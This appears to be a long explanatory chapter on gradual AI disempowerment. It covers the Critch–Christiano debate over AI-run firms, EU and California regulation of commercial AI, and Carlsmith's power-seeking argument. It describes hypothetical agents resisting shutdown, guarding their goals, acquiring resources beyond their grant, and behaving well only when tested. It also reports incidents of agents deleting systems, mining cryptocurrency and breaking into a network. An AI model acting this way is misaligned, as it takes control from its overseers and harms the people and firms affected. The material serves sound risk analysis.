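But they didn't last, and the analogy fails here. Nobody can reverse the draining of an aquifer the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The exchange also had a way to pause trading and the authority to use it, and almost everyone wanted the fall to stop. No one has that authority over mines, power stations and freight companies in every country. In the production web, the damage also builds up over years while most people enjoy cheaper goods, so there may never be an obvious moment to pause.

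### Christiano's objections and Critch's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the story in the discussion under the post. He argued that a firm with an aligned AI manager, one that tries to do what the firm's owners want, would also automate, trade with other automated firms and grow as fast as possible. But it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food. He asked why firms with robots, land and power would let their own owners starve if food became desperately scarce, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

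Critch blamed this scenario on a failure of bargaining between companies. At first, the board meets its AI executive regularly and corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, and it loses business to rivals that hold fewer of them. The board therefore tells the executive to act without asking, even if the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but any company that did so alone would lose business, and antitrust law may hinder an agreement.

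*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models a similar failure. In an invented example, ten firms can each replace 100 workers with software. Each replacement saves the firm $10,000, but the lost wages reduce customers' spending, which costs the ten firms $15,000 in profit, shared equally. The firm that replaces the worker bears only $1,500 of that, so it gains $8,500. If every firm makes all 100 replacements, each saves $1 million but loses $1.5 million, leaving it $500,000 worse off. A firm that held back while the other nine went ahead would lose $1.35 million. In the model, the total loss grows with the square of the excess automation.

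This partly answers Christiano, because each firm serves its owners faithfully and the owners still lose. But the loss is much less severe than starvation, and a tax or a limit on automation could prevent it. The model also depends on firms needing human customers, whereas the firms in Critch's loop can eventually sell to each other.

Christiano didn't accept that Critch's AI executives were aligned. He saw a textbook case of misalignment in an executive that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas 1 stays at 1. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them.

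They also disagreed about cooperation. Critch suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate better with each other than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete case, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate that behaviour. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, which companies run by people can also do.

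In the original story, each firm roughly maximised production, and Christiano asked why any shareholder would want that. In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling, the software learns to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human executives. This is a believable way for a company to acquire aims that its owners never chose. It also partly supports Christiano's criticism, because the fault is now in the company's own software, which is the kind of failure he said the story needed.

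### What it costs to keep people in charge

The dispute is over whether boards would stop checking their AI managers and then be unable to resume. The earlier steps are fairly ordinary business behaviour, and the last ones follow if nobody can give the firms new instructions. The answer depends on how much a company loses by keeping people in charge.

Christiano thinks the cost is very small. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. If both earn the same return, the second owner's share of the economy shrinks to

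G^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

of its original size, where G is how many times the economy has grown. Christiano estimated that after 10,000-fold growth the share would have fallen by about half. The formula gives a fall of only 31%, which helps his case. The owner would still be nearly 6,900 times as rich as at the start.

But the calculation covers only the money spent on people, while Critch was worried about the time that oversight takes. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one without board meetings grows by 10% a year. If meetings cut the other firm's growth to 9.9%, it will be 96% as large as the first after 50 years. If they cut it to 8%, it will be 40% as large. Neither Critch nor Christiano had data showing which case is closer to reality. The effect on growth probably varies by industry, since a trading firm can lose a deal in a second and a builder can usually wait a few days.

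Governments could also force every firm to bear the cost. Carl Shulman, another participant, noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion economy, and China more than $14 trillion. Their governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Shulman thought that if AI advisers honestly told these governments what was coming, there were few enough of them to reach an agreement, and they would have the power to enforce it. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would instead race each other into extinction this century.

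Christiano seems right about the story as written, because software that lets its owners starve when they ask for food is defective by any normal standard. Critch better explains why companies might use such software anyway, and why each might be afraid to withdraw it first. He agreed with another reader's summary that fixing either the faulty alignment or the failed coordination would make the story much less plausible. The production web therefore requires both failures to persist for years.

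Critch has since become far more pessimistic. In his 2024 post, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of an early advanced system. This is partly because he thinks some people would accept being replaced. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. That is a personal impression, and outsiders can't check the forecast he partly bases on it.

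### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader argument for why governments might fail to step in. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work, companies and states lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

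The pressures then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes replacement easier. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens. Firms and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so fewer people could do the work if they had to.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 90 of the 100 units an economy produces. If the economy then grows fiftyfold and their share falls to 5%, they receive 250 units. They are almost three times as rich but control very little, which is relative disempowerment. But if machines compete with farms for land and energy, and this raises the price of food fivefold, those 250 units buy only as much food as 50 did before. People could then afford 44% less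 food than at the start, even though the economy would look very successful. If such losses continued, people would be unable to meet even basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control, in which people depend on automated processes and forget the skills they would need to take over again. People used such skills to keep Maersk's cargo moving in 2017.

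*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that people who lose their wages can still own shares, land and other capital. All the income goes to human owners unless AI systems earn wages, which governments can tax. It is also hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition strip them of power when honest AI advisers could warn them. The paper concludes that the convincing versions of the argument rely on either misaligned AI or a small group gaining power over everyone else. Its rough guess is that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these.

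Kulveit's side has answered that owning a broad share of the economy is difficult while technology is transforming it. Most of the new wealth could end up in companies that didn't exist when people bought their shares. Kulveit's side also argues that property rights are less secure than people in rich, stable countries assume, a claim that plenty of historical examples support.

Political power is also harder to assess than income. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers corporations run by AI, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these powers would still have much effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone isn't disempowerment, because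 people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules.

The critics' preferred alternative could also reach the threshold of 10 million deaths. If a small group owned the automated economy and neglected everyone else, millions could go hungry even though the group was fully in control. The famine of China's Great Leap Forward, for example, happened under a government run by humans.

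### How autonomously firms run today

No known group of companies is close to forming a closed loop. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) reports that fully automated production of components is standard practice, while companies are still exploring fully automated factories. It also argues that software with automatic payments could publish a newsletter indefinitely without human oversight, but the newsletter would still depend on people to maintain the servers and the power supply.

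Companies have automated management mostly at the lowest levels. Meituan's dispatch software assigns orders to couriers without a person approving each one, while the system Amazon planned to try in a warehouse only makes suggestions to a manager. Replacing the chief executive of a large freight company with an AI system would be a much bigger change than either.

Evidence on competitive pressure is mixed. After its coding agent deleted a working system, Amazon required peer review for changes to live systems, accepting slower work in exchange for fewer failures. Critch's boards do the opposite. But Amazon is large and profitable enough to tolerate the delay, and the agent's mistake was easy to see. A smaller firm whose software made slightly worse decisions every week might never see a reason to slow down.

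A fall in the share of income that goes to workers is an imperfect early warning of loss of control, because it could have other causes, such as weaker unions. A more specific sign would be mines, power companies and freight firms increasing their output with almost no staff while selling mainly to each other. It would be even more worrying if a board told its company to stop doing something and couldn't make it stop.

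## How laws decide which companies' AI to watch

A regulator can notice that a company has stopped obeying its board only if someone is already watching that company. Nobody can inspect all commercial software, so legislators have to decide where to look. The European Union (EU) and California go by what a system is for, how many people use it, or how capable it is. They mostly estimate capability from the amount of computation used to train the system. A company's line of business directly affects only what its systems are for, and even that matters less than one might expect.

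### Use: the EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The high-risk class includes some AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Any other system, however much harm it might do, is high-risk only if its use is listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including policing, education, employment and critical infrastructure.

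Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. A company can exempt a listed system that does only a minor job, such as sorting documents for someone to judge, but not one that profiles people.

Social media feeds are not on the list of high-risk uses. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out. The European Commission does count software that targets job adverts at users of those networks as high-risk, because it affects who hears about a vacancy. The list also includes AI intended to influence elections, but that probably doesn't cover a feed designed to get clicks, even if it also shifts political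 opinions.

### Where courier dispatch falls

Software that assigns orders to couriers doesn't fall under the critical infrastructure entry, even though people depend on deliveries of food and medicine. The entry covers "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't list food or parcels, and "road traffic" means managing the roads, not driving on them. The European Commission also limits the entry to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, and to software that directly protects people or property from physical harm, which excludes software that only makes a service faster or cheaper.

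Dispatch AI can still be high-risk under the worker management category. The list includes AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and AI that monitors or evaluates workers. Under the draft guidelines, a program that always picks the courier nearest the restaurant is generally not high-risk, but a program that skips the nearest courier because they refused three orders yesterday is high-risk.

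Meituan's dispatch software would be a harder case if it ran in Europe. It predicts how late each courier would be with a given order. If it uses only distance, traffic and the speed of the kitchen, it relies on neutral facts about the job. If it also uses the courier's own past speed, it probably relies on what the guidelines call "inferred productivity traits". Two companies could therefore have different legal duties even if their software produced the same assignments.

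Even when dispatch software is classed as high-risk, the classification isn't meant to prevent food shortages. Recital 57 of the European Union's AI Act justifies the worker-management entry by the effect such software can have on people's careers, livelihoods and rights. An inspector would want to know whether the software treats some couriers unfairly, but would have little reason to find out how a city would get food if the software stopped working.

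The doctoral researcher Zahra Yusifli argues that the AI Act doesn't do enough for the workers either. She thinks rules modelled on product safety can't deal with an employer's power over its staff, and that separate workplace rules should supplement them. Illinois has had such a rule since January 2026, which bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in ways that discriminate.

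### The case for judging by use, and a fire alarm

Judging AI by its use makes sense because the same method can be trivial in one job and vital in another. The EU's list includes software that dispatches ambulances but not software that dispatches pizza couriers. This lets a small shop plan its deliveries without hiring a lawyer, and lets regulators concentrate on systems whose mistakes could ruin or end someone's life.

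The weakness is that a system can cause harm by stopping, whatever its purpose. In the draft guidelines, an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but AI that predicts the load on the network or optimises it is not. By that reasoning, an AI version of the AWS software that erased a database's address in October 2025 would probably not be high-risk either, because its purpose isn't to protect people from hazards such as fire. The European Commission reasons similarly that a fault in traffic software that only analyses the flow of vehicles may make a service unavailable, but isn't inherently responsible for harm. That is reasonable for an outage of a few hours, but in one lasting several weeks, the loss of the service would itself kill people.

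The law itself may be broader than the guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as either a part whose purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or a part whose failure endangers them. Software that balances an electricity grid to save money might meet the second definition even though nobody installed it for safety. An introductory passage in the regulation excludes systems that serve only efficiency or convenience, but this exclusion is part of an explanation of what a safety function is, which matters only for the first definition.

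The Commission wrote its draft two months before the amendment, and the draft isn't binding. Final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the law. The EU's Court of Justice would have final authority over how the law is interpreted.

### Reach: 45 million people or 10,000 businesses

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks from the recommender systems that choose what appears in users' feeds. The assessment must cover illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. The companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

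Counting users lets regulators start asking questions without first proving harm. The feed experiments found changes of a point or two in political attitudes, which matter little for one person but could matter across a continent. The July amendment relies on similar reasoning. It puts AI built into the platforms under the AI Office, a part of the Commission, citing the European Union's concern about the platforms' reach and potential for "complex and large societal harms". The risk assessment under the Digital Services Act remains the starting point.

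But a fixed user threshold that suits a market as big as the EU can miss a platform used by much of a smaller country's population. In 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, which was less than half the European threshold but 40% of the country's population. A Myanmar law with a threshold of a tenth of the population would have applied from 5 million users. European regulators would also have had no particular duty to examine Facebook's Burmese-language feed, since the act concerns risks in the EU.

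User numbers are also a poor measure of how much others depend on a company, which is the bigger worry with a cloud company. The Digital Services Act's threshold doesn't apply to renting out servers, so the Commission's list of very large platforms includes Amazon's store but not its cloud division. Separate EU cybersecurity rules do cover cloud companies, whether or not they use AI.

The AI Act has another measure of reach, for general-purpose models. Its *Annex XIII* lists criteria by which the Commission may single out a model for extra duties. One criterion is a high impact on the EU market, which the EU presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model. This comes closer to measuring dependence, because each of those businesses may have customers of its own, but every business counts equally, whether it is a florist or a hospital.

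Passing the 10,000 threshold doesn't automatically trigger the extra duties. The European Union's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment that also considers the model's training data, autonomy and access to tools. It is unclear whether popularity alone could be enough. *Article 51* suggests that it could, because it allows the Commission to designate a model for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models. But the European Union defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A mediocre model rented by half of Europe's restaurants would meet the test in Article 51 but might not fit this definition.

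### Capability: 10²⁵ operations in Europe, 10²⁶ in California

Both jurisdictions use training computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, because tests of ability are expensive and go out of date. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must then test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

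The AI Act doesn't define systemic risk by a number of deaths. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's examples, which include weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. They reviewed 86 academic works and sorted the risks into 13 categories, from warfare to the loss of democratic trust. They conclude that such risks tend to build up over time and rarely have a single source. They didn't assess how plausible any of the risks were.

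The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Researchers' threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as high, so the law seems extremely broad.

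Its other conditions make it much narrower. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the harm must come from a single incident, the damage must be to property, and the model must do one of several listed things. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, these include giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, committing some serious crimes such as murder, and escaping the developer's or user's control.

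The death toll from the violence in Myanmar was at least 200 times SB 53's threshold, but the law wouldn't cover it because the harm built up through countless posts and the feed wasn't a general-purpose model. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Even if a language model had written that update by mistake, SB 53 wouldn't cover it, because the losses were mostly lost business rather than property damage and the law's list of covered causes doesn't include honest mistakes. SB 53 mainly covers direct harm and leaves out most shared failures and any harm that accumulates.

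Few companies have to comply with California's SB 53. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The main duty, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, is to publish a framework explaining how the developer decides whether a model's abilities pose a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's own analysis notes that the law prescribes no particular standard for this decision. A developer could therefore set a very high threshold for danger and comply by describing it accurately.

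New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers of frontier models and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

The best argument for a computation threshold is that it doesn't depend on the developer's sector. A food-delivery company that trains a very large model has the same duties as an AI laboratory. The developer can also estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what customers will use the model for.

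Training computation is a poor measure of which systems a model can access, though. ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency, uses 3 billion parameters per token. Even if its developers had trained it on as much text as LongCat-2.0, the training would have taken about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the European threshold. ROME caused trouble because it could run commands on a cloud server. Training methods also improve, so a model just below the threshold today may be more capable than one well above it two years ago.

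The EU can partly correct for this. The European Commission advises that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it decides whether to designate the model behind an agent. But the Commission has to notice the model first, which is hard when only a company's own staff use the agent.

### Four systems under the three tests

The table shows how the European and Californian rules apply to four systems, assuming that the dispatch system and the coding agent operate in Europe and that the retailer rents its model from another company.

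| System | Use | Reach | Capability or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | Not on the high-risk list | Well above 45 million EU users, so the company must assess systemic risks | A narrow system, so neither threshold applies |
| Courier dispatch | High-risk if it uses ratings, refusals or similar behaviour; not critical infrastructure | No threshold for dispatch itself | A narrow system, so neither threshold applies |
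| LongCat-2.0 | Depends on what someone builds with it | Unclear, with no known count of European business users | Close to the EU's threshold; about a tenth of California's |
| A retailer's coding agent | Writing software is not on the list | Unclear if the retailer runs a very large online marketplace | The model's developer has the duties, unless the retailer retrains the model heavily |

Facebook's feed is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. A regulator that relied only on the high-risk list would ignore it, despite what happened in Myanmar.

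It is unclear whether LongCat-2.0 meets the thresholds for computation or reach. Its estimated training computation is too close to 10²⁵ operations to tell which side of that line it falls on. The model is free to download in Europe, which probably brings it within the AI Act, and an open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. Meituan could still argue that LongCat-2.0 lacks high-impact capabilities because it trails the leading models. Its reach is hard to measure because people can download the weights without registering with Meituan, so ten thousand European firms could be running private copies without being counted as registered business users.

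California wouldn't regulate LongCat-2.0, based on the figures Meituan has published. Meituan's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so the model falls outside the law only because it was trained with too little computation. A successor trained with ten times as much would be covered.

The retailer's coding agent is covered by fewer of the rules than any other system in the table, although an agent of this kind deleted a working system at Amazon. Its purpose is to write code, and the high-risk list doesn't take into account how important the code is or what permissions the engineer running the agent has. If the retailer also has a marketplace with 45 million users, the AI Office supervises AI that is "integrated into" the platform. That clearly includes an assistant that answers shoppers' questions, but it may not include an agent that rewrites the checkout and then stops running,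 even though such an agent could do more damage.

Under the amended AI Act, who supervises an agent also depends on who makes the model it runs on. If one corporate group makes both, the AI Office is usually responsible. If a retailer builds an agent on another firm's model, national authorities usually supervise the agent and the Commission supervises the model. After a failure, the national authorities and the Commission would have to work out whether the model produced bad advice or the retailer gave it too much access.

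The law is even less clear when a company retrains another firm's model. European Commission guidance from 2025 treats the company as the developer of a new model if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which is far more than a retailer would need for a coding agent. California's law counts the original training and later fine-tuning together, so a large retailer that lightly adapted a model already above 10²⁶ operations might have "trained" a frontier model, though legislators were surely thinking of the laboratory that built it.

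### Enforcement so far

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no regulator has penalised a company for breaking them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared.

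Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because a private company's high-risk system that is in use before the deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A delivery company could go on ranking couriers by their refusals after 2027 with the program it has today. Companies adjust such programs constantly, as Meituan did during the covid pandemic, and the law doesn't specify how many small adjustments add up to a significant change.

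The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but no fine is publicly known. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter business premises, examine data and order a company to give it access to the system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the penalty would be up to $5 million a day.

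Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is further along. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, over misleading blue tick marks, a poor archive of adverts, and researchers' access to data. The Commission did not have to show that the feed's ranking had harmed anyone. In January 2026 the Commission widened an older investigation of X to include its move to a ranking system based on Grok.

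SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only California's attorney general can sue under it, for at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. No penalty is publicly known. Incident reports go confidentially to the state's emergency office, which doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The definition of a reportable incident depends largely on death or bodily injury, so it may not have covered the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

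## Does the sector in which an AI starts change the risk?

European law treats an AI fire alarm differently from an AI that dispatches pizza deliveries because of the work they do, while computation thresholds apply whatever the developer's business. Regulating by use suits narrow systems, because the harm they can do depends almost entirely on where a company installs them. Thresholds are better suited to capable agents, which might get hold of money, machines or networks that their first owners never gave them. The easier that is, the less an agent's starting sector matters.

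### What an AI gets from its first business

A company's line of business influences what its AI learns to do, what the AI can control on its first day, how closely people watch it, and how much it costs to switch off. These differ a lot between a retailer, a power-grid operator and a biology laboratory:

| | Retailer | Power-grid operator | Biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal and data | More sales; orders, prices, returns | Supply that matches demand; sensor readings | Better predictions; gene sequences, test results |
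| First access | Customer accounts, stock, payments | Switches and generators | Lab robots, stored samples, DNA suppliers |
| Supervision | Ordinary IT controls | Control-room staff, reliability rules | Biosafety rules, written mainly for organisms and staff |
| Cost of a shutdown | Lost sales | Possibly a blackout | Delayed experiments |

A laboratory's AI might learn which changes make a virus spread faster, even if the laboratory is only trying to develop vaccines, whereas an AI trained only on shopping data would learn nothing about viruses. The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that a deep understanding of nature is always useful for harm as well as good. One of his examples is a mousepox virus that scientists accidentally engineered in the 2000s and that killed even vaccinated mice.

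The sector has less influence on what a general-purpose model learns. Even Alibaba's ROME learned mostly from code in its early training, as it might have at any AI laboratory.

The three businesses differ most in what their AI can access at first. A retailer's agent that goes wrong can send people the wrong items, while an agent that controls a power grid's switches can black out a city. Bales (2025) warns in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that failures of AI in critical infrastructure could cause blackouts and shut hospitals. He adds that people have accidents too, so AI makes things worse only if it does more damage than whatever it replaced. That could happen if a company accepts more mistakes because the software is cheap, or if the software makes fewer mistakes but connects so many systems that each mistake does far more damage. Suppose human operators cause ten faults a year, each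 of which cuts off 1,000 homes, and software causes one fault in ten years, which cuts off 10 million. Although the software fails less often, it cuts off 100 times as many homes in an average year.

Supervision partly makes up for this, because grid operators and laboratories are used to thinking about deadly risks and retailers mostly aren't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), expect market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent many AI accidents, and regulation to address the rest. A shop has a strong reason to prevent a broken checkout because it loses the sales, but it has less reason to prevent its agent from breaking into another firm's network, because the other firm bears much of the loss. Even in a laboratory, a biosafety inspector might check every freezer without asking what the software can order.

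The sectors rank differently again by how disruptive a shutdown would be. The laboratory has perhaps the most dangerous access, but it can usually stop its experiments for a month. A grid operator that has let its manual skills lapse may have to keep a faulty system running while engineers work on it. The retailer can close its website within minutes if somebody notices the problem and the agent is still running on machines the retailer controls.

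### Why a shopping agent might seek power

The argument that the starting sector is unimportant begins with the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea from the paperclip story that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Carlsmith gives a careful version of it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines power as anything, such as money, computing, energy or influence over people, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Power gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely to have one that it rates highly, whatever its goal.

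Carlsmith takes a list of these intermediate goals from Bostrom, who was following a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. They would apply to an agent whose only goal is to increase a shop's sales:

- **Staying in operation.** An agent that someone has switched off sells nothing.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If engineers retrain the agent to reduce returns, it may sell less.
- **Thinking better.** Better forecasts bring in more customers.
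- **Better technology.** Faster warehouses can ship more goods.
- **More resources.** Money buys advertising, and computing power buys better forecasts.

All five still make sense if the goal is hours of uninterrupted electricity or diseases cured instead of sales. If the thesis is right, engineers can't assume that an agent will behave harmlessly because its business goal is harmless.

There is some experimental support from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could climb them. Carlsmith points out that this world was very simple and that it is unclear how much the players planned. The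 objects also strongly affected who won. The experiment shows that training can lead AIs to take control of resources without being rewarded for it, but not that a shopping agent would try to do so in the real world.

Sceptics reply that people make plans too, and most don't spend their lives chasing power. Carlsmith thinks this is mostly because power is hard to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, the starting sector matters because some businesses give an agent much easier access to power than others do. An agent that controls a grid needs only to misuse the control it has, while the shopping agent first has to get through several companies' defences.

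### Which systems the argument covers

Carlsmith applies his argument only to AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, science, persuasion or business strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that model is good enough for them to predict what would happen if they had more computing power, or if they tried to stop people from turning them off.

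AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness. By the same reasoning, UPS's routing program arguably plans, since it searches a map for a good route, but the map doesn't include managers or off switches.

He also describes an AI that controls an electricity grid. Because its objective is faulty, it sends power to town A and none to town B during certain storms, and people in town B could die. But the AI doesn't hack into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take it off the grid, so the damage is limited to what it can do with the control it already has.

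The sector does matter for a system like this. If the same faulty program managed a shop's stockroom, town B would run out of umbrellas. Most commercial AI in use today, including feeds and dispatch software, is of this kind.

Carlsmith regards convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions, even among systems that have all three properties. It depends on the agent's objectives being faulty. Training might also teach an agent never to consider plans that involve seizing power, although the agent would then have to keep ignoring steps it could see would help. He thinks such training would be hard to rely on but doesn't rule it out.

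Two other ways to make an agent safer depend partly on its line of business. One is to give it only short-term objectives, which leave little time to gather power and use it. This suits courier dispatch, where a job is over within the hour, better than a factory or a research programme, where the owner wants results over years. The other is to keep the agent specialised. An agent that is excellent at cancer research but bad at hacking seems much less dangerous than one that is good at both. But Carlsmith notes that a specialist can be dangerous within its own field. A hacking specialist can copy itself from computer to computer, and a biology specialist can design a virus.

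A company can also end up with a strategic agent without buying one, perhaps by accident. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits them into tasks. Together they form an agent of the kind he worries about, even though none of them is one alone, so a retailer that inspected each program separately could miss it.

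Testing the combination might not be enough either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Such a system could behave well in a test because it knew it was being tested. A retailer with a small safety team would probably be worse at catching this than a large AI laboratory, though it isn't clear that anyone can catch it reliably.

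### How an agent could get more access

An AI agent could gain access that it wasn't given. Carlsmith's examples include breaking into computers, impersonating people, and getting people to do things for it. Some ways of gaining access would look like ordinary business. An agent with a retailer's payment account could rent cloud servers, hire freelancers through a website, or order supplies from a firm that doesn't know its customer is an AI. None of these steps requires a break-in, though an accountant might question the invoices.

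Companies may also give an AI agent this access themselves, which seems more likely because the agent needs no ill intent or special skill. Carlsmith expects that as AI gets faster and better, human checks will increasingly slow it down, and companies will be tempted to remove them. Critch goes further, arguing that competition would drive this process whichever industry went first. A retailer might begin with an agent that answers customers, then let it issue refunds, then reorder stock, and within a few years negotiate with hauliers and energy suppliers. Each step would save money, and the retailer would have no obvious point at which to stop.

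*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads even Narayanan, a leading sceptic, as predicting that AI will take over most decisions from Apple's chief executive. The post's writer worries about having misunderstood him. If the reading is right, the dispute is mostly about how quickly companies will hand decisions over to AI and how much control they will keep.

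A general-purpose model may not have a single starting sector. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that companies can apply such a model in many sectors at once, and that it could then fail in several high-stakes uses together. For example, if a hospital and a shipping firm both download LongCat-2.0, the model starts in health care and shipping, even though its developer is in food delivery.

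An agent won't necessarily get whatever it lacks. People routinely deal with untrustworthy agents by limiting what they can do. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His client pays him for the job, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. Keeping the bank password from Bob would achieve little if he were a brilliant hacker. Similarly, these methods can work on AI as long as it isn't too good at getting around them.

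### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing a model's capability, which is what it can do in a test, from its power, which is how much it can change the world. Power depends on tools, permissions, money and other people's cooperation, so a very capable model that lacks these can have little power.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. A cleverer model still needs a customer to install it, a manager to trust it and perhaps a regulator to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control such a system even if its objectives are faulty, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". One summary of their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, lists their proposed methods, including audits,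 monitoring, circuit breakers and least privilege. Least privilege, which limits an account to what its job requires, was missing when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a working system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take a long time to reach the places where it could do most harm. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, they divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. One company can invent a language model. Turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which depends on thousands of people changing how they work. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century although the harm from the delay is obvious.

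If the risk depends on limits outside the AI, the sector matters a great deal because it determines most of those limits. A shop can adopt an agent in a week, while a grid operator might spend years on tests and approvals.

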